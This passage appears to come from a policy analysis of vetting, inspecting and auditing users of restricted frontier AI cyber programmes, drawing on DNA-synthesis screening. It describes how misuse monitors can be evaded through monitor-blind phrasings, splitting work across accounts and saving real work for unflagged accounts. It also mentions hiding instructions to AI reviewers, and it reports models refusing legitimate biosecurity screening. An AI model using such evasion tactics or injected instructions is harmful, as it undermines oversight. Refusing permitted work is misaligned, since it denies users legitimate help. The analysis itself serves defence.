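Allowing for them also changes the value of random inspection. The earlier example had eight opportunists, who would each do $100,000 of harm, and two gangs, who would each do $4.6 million. Suppose the entry check is equally good against both, so that 1.16 opportunists and 0.29 gangs remain on average. Inspecting a random 20% of users for $400,000 deters the opportunists, which saves $116,000, and catches the gangs a fifth of the time, which saves at most $267,000. The total saving is at most $383,000, slightly less than the cost. Inspecting more users doesn't help, since each extra 1% costs about $20,000 and saves about $13,000.

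### Risk-based and random selection

The provider can treat some approved users differently from others. The first check flagged some of them, and a reviewer then cleared them. This group contains about 1,900 honest users and, on average, 0.95 malicious ones, nearly two-thirds of all the malicious users who got in. Inspecting everyone in it costs $38,000 and prevents up to $950,000 of harm, whether or not the attackers fear a penalty. The 98,000 users who were never flagged include only 0.5 malicious ones on average, so the expected harm is about $5 per user.

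*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that inspecting people in proportion to their risk finds an offender no faster, on average, than picking people with equal probability, even if the risk estimates are perfectly accurate. Suppose one of N people is the offender, and pⱼ is the probability that it is person j. If each check picks person j with probability qⱼ, the average number of checks needed to find the offender is the sum of pⱼ/qⱼ over all N people. When everyone is equally likely to be picked, qⱼ is 1/N and the sum is N. When people are picked in proportion to their risk, qⱼ equals pⱼ, so each of the N terms is 1 and the sum is again N.

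Checking people in proportion to their risk works no better than checking them at random. Schneier (2009), in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, quotes Press's explanation that such profiling keeps retesting the same innocent people who happen to fit the profile. The best rule is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk. In an example from Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*, someone who is nine times as likely as others to be an offender should be checked three times as often.

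Flagged users in the example are about 98 times as likely to be malicious as the rest, so by Press's rule the provider should check them about ten times as often. It would then need about 48,000 checks on average to find an attacker, compared with 100,000 under either of the other rules.

These figures assume that screeners don't remember whom they have checked, which is more realistic for an airport than for a provider with a database. A provider that crossed off each user it cleared could check the flagged group first and then the others, needing only about 18,000 checks on average. But a log review covers only past conduct. A user who passed in March may misuse the model in April, so the provider has to put him back on the list. The best approach probably lies between sampling without memory and crossing users off permanently. It would give the flagged group a larger share of inspections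 than the square-root rule does, and inspect everyone repeatedly.

In Press's model, offenders also don't respond to the screening. An attacker who knows the profile will try not to fit it. Suppose the provider can inspect 20% of users and uses half of those inspections to check everyone in the riskiest tenth. That leaves an 11% inspection rate for everyone else. A malicious user who can get into the larger group expects to gain about $4,400 from misuse, so he goes ahead. Inspecting all users at the same 20% rate would have deterred him.

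The inspection rate needed to deter a user depends on what he gains and what he could lose, not on his estimated risk. An upper tier that offers more therefore needs a higher minimum rate, even if its members look trustworthy. The provider can use estimated risk to decide where deterrence is worth paying for. Inspecting never-flagged users at a 20% rate costs $392,000. This would prevent $500,000 of harm if every attacker were deterrable, but only about $130,000 if the attackers are the mix of opportunists and gangs.

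Secrecy makes targeted inspection cheaper. If a malicious user can't tell whether the first check flagged him, he has to allow for a 66% chance that it did. Inspecting only the flagged group would then deter him for $38,000. But he may be able to guess whether he was flagged. If other applicants heard back in two days and he waited two weeks while somebody phoned his references, he knows a person reviewed his file. A group could also open several accounts, make mildly suspicious requests from each, and save its real work for whichever account drew no response.

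A fixed profile therefore needs a random part, so that no user can be sure of avoiding inspection. Random inspections can also show what the profile misses. If reviewers open only flagged accounts, every attacker they find will fit the profile and seem to confirm it. As with a random audit of applicants, this benefit is small while attackers are rare, because 1,000 inspections of never-flagged users have only about a one in 200 chance of including an attacker. They would reveal a profile that had failed badly, but not one that missed a few people.

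### What inspectors need to see

At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for staff time, a $20 inspection lasts eight minutes. Nobody can read a month of exploit development in eight minutes, so software has to pick out the passages a person should read. If a proper inspection takes an hour, inspecting 20% of all users costs an average of $30 per user, twice the harm it could prevent. Inspecting the whole flagged group at that price costs $285,000, well below the $950,000 at stake.

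An automatic monitor can read every request. One that recognised one misuse in five would give the opportunist the same 20% chance of being caught as random inspection, as long as he couldn't predict which misuses it would recognise. But if the monitor always misses requests phrased in a certain way, an attacker who discovers that phrasing can evade it every time. Human reviewers can remove that certainty by sometimes inspecting accounts that nothing has flagged. Anthropic's published rules provide for human review of automated flags but contain nothing about random inspections.

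Some automatic checks act before the model has finished answering. OpenAI tells approved Daybreak users that its systems may still block, slow or reroute their requests, sometimes to a fallback model. These checks can prevent harm that a later log review cannot, but they immediately interrupt honest work when they flag a request by mistake.

Later inspections depend on records, so Anthropic requires data retention from most participants. It always requires retention for defensive products that members build on the model for their own customers. When customers use Claude through another company's cloud, that company's systems must allow the records to reach Anthropic. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, a customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

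Inspectors also need to know which accounts belong together. Suppose an attacker spreads one operation over five accounts and the provider inspects 20% of accounts. If each part looks suspicious by itself, the provider has a 67% chance of opening at least one of them, compared with 20% if the attacker had used a single account. But if each part looks innocent alone, only someone who sees all five can recognise the attack. Anthropic lets a customer link up to ten Google Cloud projects or AWS accounts to its organisation, which gives inspectors a way to view them together. Linking accounts can also raise the penalty, because the customer may lose all of them for misuse on one.

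Some customers can't let a provider keep their data. Amazon Bedrock, another cloud service, doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that already have a retention exemption. As a result, the only Bedrock customers with fewer safeguards are ones whose logs nobody at Anthropic will read. This is odd, but defensible if Anthropic grants exemptions only to organisations it knows well. Anthropic also plans an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. An inspector would then have records to examine, but would have to be sure that a dishonest customer couldn't delete or edit them first.

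If no records exist, the provider learns of misuse only when someone else discovers it, for example when a victim traces an attack. If that happened 5% of the time, deterring a user who gains $10,000 would take a penalty of at least $190,000. A large bank has that much to lose, but a new two-person testing firm probably doesn't, so an exemption that is safe for the bank could be unsafe for the firm even if both are equally likely to be honest.

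## Finding and correcting wrong decisions

In the example of 100,000 applicants, two-stage screening turns away about 100 honest people and lets in 1.45 malicious ones on average. Wrong rejections are about 70 times as common as wrong approvals, and they are easier to find, because an honest person may complain about a rejection, while an attacker who got in will keep quiet. But at B = $10,000, the wrong approvals cause $1.45 million of harm, more than the $1 million of honest work lost to wrong rejections, so the provider has reason to look for both.

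### A fault in OpenAI's verification

In 2026, OpenAI fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts involved. It accepted that the error was its own and apologised. It asked the affected users to verify again under its current requirements, but did not promise to restore anyone's access.

OpenAI's explanation does not make clear what had gone wrong. The fault may have let in people who should have failed, in which case a new check was necessary. But if it affected people who had passed properly, OpenAI could have restored their status without asking them for anything.

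In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the first poster describes losing access to Daybreak Blue in August after using it for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a technical issue was the cause and advised reapplying. The new application failed, with a message that the poster's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. Staff then said they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. Two other users described similar problems. A few posts can't show how common this was, since people who regained access had little reason to write. Outsiders also can't check whether the posters were eligible.

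OpenAI's support staff were following a rule that bars them from overriding a verification decision, granting access, or giving details of the checks behind a result. Like OpenAI's account recovery rules, this hinders impostors, but it also prevents support from helping an honest user whom the automatic check has misjudged.

Software faults can do more damage than careless reviewers because they affect many people at once. If a fault cut off 1% of the honest users in the example, about 1,000 people would lose access, ten times as many as the reviewers wrongly reject. If access is worth $10,000 per person over a 50-week year, each week without it would cost them about $200,000 in total.

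In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing the photo ID check and still being refused. OpenAI's staff replied that the programme did not support retries or appeals at that time. The researcher said Anthropic had approved them instantly. The two programmes have different rules, so Anthropic's approval doesn't prove that OpenAI's refusal was wrong. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* describes the same difficulty among companies that make DNA to order. Each company develops its own criteria for filling an order, so the outcome depends partly on how much risk it will accept.

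### Honest people who never apply

Rejection figures leave out honest people who look at the requirements and give up. Even reasonable requirements can exclude them. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes standard customer forms for DNA orders, developed by IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva. One common check compares the customer's email address with their institution's domain, but DNA providers told IBBIS that legitimate researchers in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even at well-established universities.

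An early draft of the form for sensitive orders also required established institutions to sign off on the work. IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, had no formal approval process. It changed the guidance to accept other evidence, such as proof that the institution is a legal entity and gives biosafety training. IBBIS could correct this mistake early because it had asked people in the field to comment on a draft. An AI provider could ask a few dozen honest researchers in different countries to try a new form before using it to reject anyone.

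Some rules exclude whole groups. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it doesn't approve anyone whose identity check shows that they are under 18. A skilled tester in an excluded country can't gain access by providing better evidence, but an attacker there might borrow an identity from another country, which cost about $2,000 in the earlier example.

Privacy concerns can also keep honest people away. A researcher who values access at $2,000 but would pay $2,500 to keep her face and work records out of a company's files won't apply. An identity thief submits someone else's documents and gives up less of his own privacy, so this requirement can deter him less.

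A provider could estimate how many suitable people aren't applying by comparing its applicants with a public list of people who would probably qualify, such as researchers credited with finding software flaws. If 10% of those researchers lived in India but only 2% of applicants did, something would be keeping Indian researchers from applying. The provider would still have to ask some of them why.

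### How many attempts to allow

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of approval each time, independent of earlier attempts. If he applied every week for a year, his chance of succeeding at least once would be

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The calculation assumes that the provider reviews each application without considering earlier ones. A provider can instead link each application to the applicant's previous attempts. If an applicant claimed to be a website tester in March and a malware analyst in April, a reviewer who sees both forms can ask why. If the second form repeats the first, the reviewer has no reason to reach a different decision. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence, but it doesn't say how it treats earlier applications or whether it limits how many times someone can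 apply.

Linking repeat applications depends on the identity check, because an attacker with a new identity looks like a new applicant. If each application has a 5% chance of success, he needs 20 identities on average. A gang that values access at $500,000 would pay $40,000 for 20 borrowed identities at $2,000 each, but it would not try if it had to fabricate firms at $30,000 each, for a total of $600,000.

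Honest applicants need a second chance but rarely need many more. If each independent attempt wrongly rejects 5% of them, two attempts leave 0.25% rejected and three leave about 0.01%. An attacker with a 5% chance of getting in on each attempt has a 14% chance over three. Further attempts help almost nobody except attackers, so a provider could reasonably allow two or three and require new evidence after that.

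Camera and software failures deserve different treatment because they are weak evidence about the applicant. The researcher refused by OpenAI mentioned a colleague who was approved after several tries on different devices. OpenAI now lets people retry verification if the process offers another attempt. A provider could freely allow retries when a photo is blurred, as long as it keeps the earlier attempts on file.

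### What an appeal should add

Applicants who make a second attempt apply again, while those who appeal ask someone to reconsider the decision. Reconsideration is risky because screening has already concentrated malicious applicants among the people it rejects. In the example, the rejected group contains about 100 honest people and 8.55 malicious ones, or only about 12 honest people for each malicious one.

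Suppose they all appeal, and new reviewers independently make the same kinds of mistakes as the original ones. The new reviewers reinstate 95 honest people and 0.855 attackers. At B = $10,000 and H = $1 million, this recovers $950,000 of honest work, causes $855,000 of harm and costs about $22,000 in staff time. The net gain is only about $73,000. If the new reviewers read the same files and tend to repeat the earlier mistakes, even that gain may disappear.

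An appeal that brings in new evidence can do much better. Suppose reviewers phone a client whom the first reviewer never contacted, and reinstate 80% of the honest people and 2% of the malicious ones. At $500 per appeal, the net gain is about $575,000. At B = $1,000, however, the same appeals would lose money. Reviewers would have to reinstate honest people at about 85 times the rate of malicious ones to break even before staff costs.

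| Form of appeal | Mistakes it can correct | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| New reviewer, same file | Careless reading | Repeats any mistake that the file invites |
| Stated reason, then new evidence | Missing or misunderstood documents | Shows attackers what to improve |
| Live interview | A weak written application | Favours confident speakers |
| Outside reviewer | Unfair rules or a conflict of interest | Slower, and exposes confidential work to another organisation |

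The hardest choice is how much to tell rejected applicants about the reasons. "Your certificate is out of date" helps an honest applicant and gives an attacker almost no information beyond the published requirements. "Your payment card matches one from a banned account" would help an attacker avoid the same mistake. A provider could explain failures of published requirements and keep its fraud checks secret. It could also have a separate team review fraud flags, so that applicants can have a decision reviewed without learning what triggered the flag.

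Appeals also help find faults in the process. If ten people win their appeals and all hold the same kind of passport, the provider should look for other rejected applicants with that passport who never appealed.

DNA companies faced the question of appeals before AI providers did. In 2010, the US health department published voluntary guidance on screening DNA customers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the department declined to add an appeal process for denied orders because companies already reserved the right to refuse orders for many reasons. But it did add a way for customers without an institution or publications to show they were legitimate by providing references. This reduces the need for appeals by helping some honest people get approved the first time.

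Carter and colleagues discuss a more ambitious remedy, a transferable approval that many DNA providers would accept. An honest researcher would have to prove herself only once, and a small company wouldn't have to judge people it knows nothing about. But a wrong decision would spread to every provider that relied on it, so the case for a proper appeal would be stronger.

### Test applications and audits

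Attackers who are approved by mistake won't report it, so the provider has to measure wrong approvals itself. It can submit test applications that should be rejected, investigate a random sample of approved users, or have several reviewers judge the same files.

For an authorised test, the provider might hire a security firm to invent a company and apply in its name. The reviewers shouldn't know which application is the test, but someone senior has to know, so that they can cancel the access if the application is approved. Some parts of the process, such as the identity check, are hard to test lawfully because forging a passport is a crime, even for a test. A contractor could instead use his own passport and give a false purpose, which would test the purpose check but not the identity check.

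If all 20 test applications fail, the true pass rate could still be 14%. At that rate, the provider would see 20 failures in a row about 5% of the time, so it can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The two-stage check in the example lets through 14.5% of malicious applicants, and it would still stop all 20 test applications in about one of every 23 such series.

When no test succeeds, the upper limit on the pass rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

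| Tests, all unsuccessful | Highest pass rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Small tests are much better at revealing a bad process. If eight out of eight applications succeed, the true pass rate is at least 69% at the same level of confidence.

The provider also can't work out from the pass rate alone how many attackers it has admitted, because it doesn't know how many apply. At a 14% pass rate, it would admit an average of 1.4 attackers if ten applied and 14 if a hundred did. An audit of approved users measures the number more directly. Investigators choose approvals at random and check everything they can, including clients, employers and logs.

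For dangerous biology, with B at $10,000 and H at $1 billion, the rejection threshold given earlier was one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the share of malicious users among approvals is below this threshold, the provider would have to audit about 300,000 approvals and find no malicious users. That is three times the number of applicants in the example. At $200 each, the audits would cost $60 million, and thorough investigations would cost far more.

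The auditors would also need to be extremely accurate. If they missed half of the malicious users, the provider would need 600,000 audits. If they wrongly accused one honest user in 1,000, the original 300,000 audits would produce about 300 false accusations and at most a few correct ones. No realistic audit can establish such a low rate of malicious users. For biology, a provider has to rely on other grounds for confidence, such as knowing its approved institutions well or blocking some abilities for everyone.

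Test applications can also help keep reviewers alert. Adding 20 of them to the roughly 2,009 flagged applications would raise the share that deserve rejection from about one in 210 to one in 69. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the testers' habits instead of the attackers'.

### Comparing reviewers

When two reviewers judge the same file differently, at least one may have made a mistake, and the provider can find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence that they judged it correctly, because both may have missed the same thing.

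*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) compared two human experts with five AI models at verifying customers. The study used 41 customer profiles, built from the public records of life scientists and each paired with a simulated order for a sensitive DNA sequence. The experts and models looked up each customer's employer, type of institution, email domain and any sanctions. They also searched for related research, which the study scored separately.

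The experts correctly decided whether to flag a concern 89.0% of the time, and the best AI model did so 90.2% of the time. With only 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more, so this gap is too small to show which was more accurate. Screening cost $14.04 per customer with the experts and $1.18 with the model, which includes a person's time to read the model's report and decide on the order. The study didn't score that person's decisions.

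Accuracy also varied by region, and the models did best with European customers. They missed a problem in 15% of their checks on Chinese customers' email domains, compared with under 5% elsewhere. A provider that looked only at its overall accuracy could therefore overlook a problem that affects one country. The exact figures are uncertain because only twelve of the profiles were Chinese and seven came from Europe or Australia.

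Acelas and colleagues warn that people with little public record may face slower or stricter review. Their test probably understates this problem, because they could include only researchers with a public record. They had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because the models' biosecurity safeguards often made them refuse to do the screening, even though it was legitimate biosecurity work.

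A provider could run the same comparison on a larger set of its own files, from more countries. If it removed names and nationalities from some copies of the files, it could also see whether those details changed reviewers' decisions.

### Tests of DNA companies

Test orders placed with DNA companies are the closest precedent for test applications, because these companies also sell a product that is nearly always useful and occasionally dangerous. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) describe ordering DNA related to a regulated virus, and in some cases to a regulated toxin as well, from 38 companies. Law enforcement knew about the test. The material was legal to sell, but US guidance advised companies that found such sequences to confirm the customer had a legitimate need for them.

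The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office of a non-profit without a laboratory as the delivery address. Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped the orders. Only one of the 36 asked for a third party's authorisation, and it did so for the toxin but not the virus.

Several weeks later, when the researchers expected law enforcement to have spoken to the companies, they retested eight US firms outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders. All eight shipped the order, and none asked for authorisation or verified the customer's identity.

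According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the consortium called the original test misleading because the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its members had screened them correctly. This account is hard to reconcile with Edison and colleagues' description of an unknown customer at a desk-based non-profit. Future testers could avoid such a dispute by keeping a full record of what each company was told and what it asked.

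The test also couldn't distinguish companies that failed to notice a problem from those that noticed and shipped anyway. Several consortium members told the researchers that they had detected the sequences but sold them because each item was legal and harmless by itself. Some said they would lose customers if they asked for authorisation that their competitors didn't require. Better detection wouldn't help a company in that position, but a rule that applied to every company might. An AI provider should therefore record why a test application succeeded as well as whether it did.

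Edison and colleagues told the companies about their findings privately and waited more than 90 days before publishing. Others have tried to make such testing routine. A guide from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, advises DNA companies to test their sequence screening periodically, internally or with outside partners. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), set out a plan for tests in 2024 and 2025 that would vary both the customer and the sequence and follow each order through the whole process. EBRC (2025) also asked the US government to support such tests by trusted third parties.

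Varying the customer would be particularly useful for AI access. A provider could send the same project description from a large company, a two-person firm and an independent researcher, and compare the decisions. If only the large company is approved, the result can also help the provider find wrong rejections.

### Why past accuracy overstates future accuracy

Applicants respond to the rules, so even a perfect record of last year's decisions would be an unreliable guide to next year's. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters, models this problem. A decision-maker publishes a rule for sorting people, and each person then changes what the decision-maker sees if a better result is worth the effort or expense. The decision-maker should choose the rule that will be most accurate after those changes, which may not be the one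 that best fits past data.

Suppose a provider scores each applicant's security record from zero to ten. In last year's applications, 90% of honest people and 10% of malicious ones scored six or more. A pass mark of six therefore looks 90% accurate on both groups, and the provider announces it. Another 40% of the malicious applicants had scored between three and five. If padding a record costs $3,000 a point and access is worth $10,000, each of them can reach six by spending at most $9,000. They all now pass, and the share of malicious applicants who succeed rises from 10% to 50%.

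Raising the pass mark to nine would exclude those people again, since someone who starts at five would have to spend $12,000 to reach it. But an honest tester with a score of six would have to do enough extra work to gain three points, although six was enough before. A gang that values access at $500,000 could still buy any score.

To allow for this when measuring accuracy, a provider can give testers the published rules and a realistic budget, so that they prepare as an attacker would. It can also repeat the tests each time the rules change and check whether scores cluster just above a new pass mark. Clustering suggests that applicants are aiming for the mark, although honest people will do that too.

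Acelas and colleagues similarly distinguish accuracy on honest profiles from accuracy under deception. In a small additional test, they gave all ten versions of their AI reviewers an invented laboratory whose name resembled a real company's. The reviewers detected most of the warning signs, but eight of the ten misidentified the laboratory as the real company. Applicants might also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in their submitted text. A test that used only honest scientists' files would not show how reviewers respond to either trick.

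### Private companies as gatekeepers

Testing can show whether a provider follows its rules accurately, but not whether a private company should be making them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence institute, accepts that there are good reasons to vet users and offer different levels of access. Its concern is accountability: who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what people denied access can do about it.

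Hurel describes three dangers. Fragmentation means each company invents its own tiers, so even some approved researchers don't understand what access they have. Exclusion mainly affects people outside the United States. Users in allied countries could also lose access overnight, as the June export order showed when it led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. She expects this to encourage governments to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, including Chinese models.

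She uses "capture" to mean that governments could shape what the companies sell. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and one that has just had a dispute with the US government is poorly placed to refuse its requests. Being a trusted government partner may also be commercially valuable, which gives companies a reason to cooperate even with requests they dislike.

Axios is more concerned with the companies' power over security firms that need their models to compete. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview for about two months before the company expanded access in June to more than 200 companies and governments. Lobbying favours organisations that already know somebody at Anthropic. Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers, when both companies are considering selling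 shares to the public.

The companies' best answer is that objective criteria can replace personal connections. Anthropic's requirements for penetration-testing firms have moved in that direction since Hurel wrote. A firm in Nairobi can read the same requirements as one in New York, and much of the evidence comes from public registries that Anthropic doesn't control. The companies also have practical advantages as gatekeepers, because they know what their models can do, see how people use them, and can withdraw access within minutes.

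Objective criteria don't remove discretion, however. Applicants who meet Anthropic's requirements may still be refused, and Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether to withdraw access over a policy violation. Objective criteria can also be unfair, for example when they favour certificates that few people in some countries can afford. Carter and colleagues suggest a partial solution for DNA companies: agree on what every company must verify, but accept different evidence for it in different places.

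Handing the decision to governments wouldn't necessarily make it more open. Hurel cites a US executive order that gives the government early access to some models based on a classified threshold. She contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that sets out the regulator's powers to request information and evaluate models. She admits that standards bodies are slow, and suggests starting with a shared vocabulary, basic disclosure and published criteria for who counts as trusted.

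Published criteria also help attackers prepare. But a requirement that works only while it is secret is probably weak evidence, and it will fail once a few applicants compare notes.

### What the programmes disclose

Both companies publish their tiers and entry rules, and Anthropic gives more detail about the evidence it wants. Neither company appears to publish how many people apply, how many it rejects, or how these figures vary by country and type of applicant. They also don't seem to report how often rejected applicants succeed on a second attempt, how many approved users they later remove for misuse, or whether they check their own screening with test applications. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either programme is too strict or too lenient. Most of these numbers would be little help to an attacker. For example, a table of approvals by country could reveal the kind of exclusion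 that worries Hurel without disclosing how the companies check for fraud.

Publishing the results of test applications needs more care. If two of a provider's 20 test applications succeeded, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. But a gang that saw the published result might assume a 10% chance of success, and spending $30,000 to fabricate a firm would then look like a good investment if access were worth $500,000. The provider could fix the weakness and rerun the tests before publishing both sets of results.
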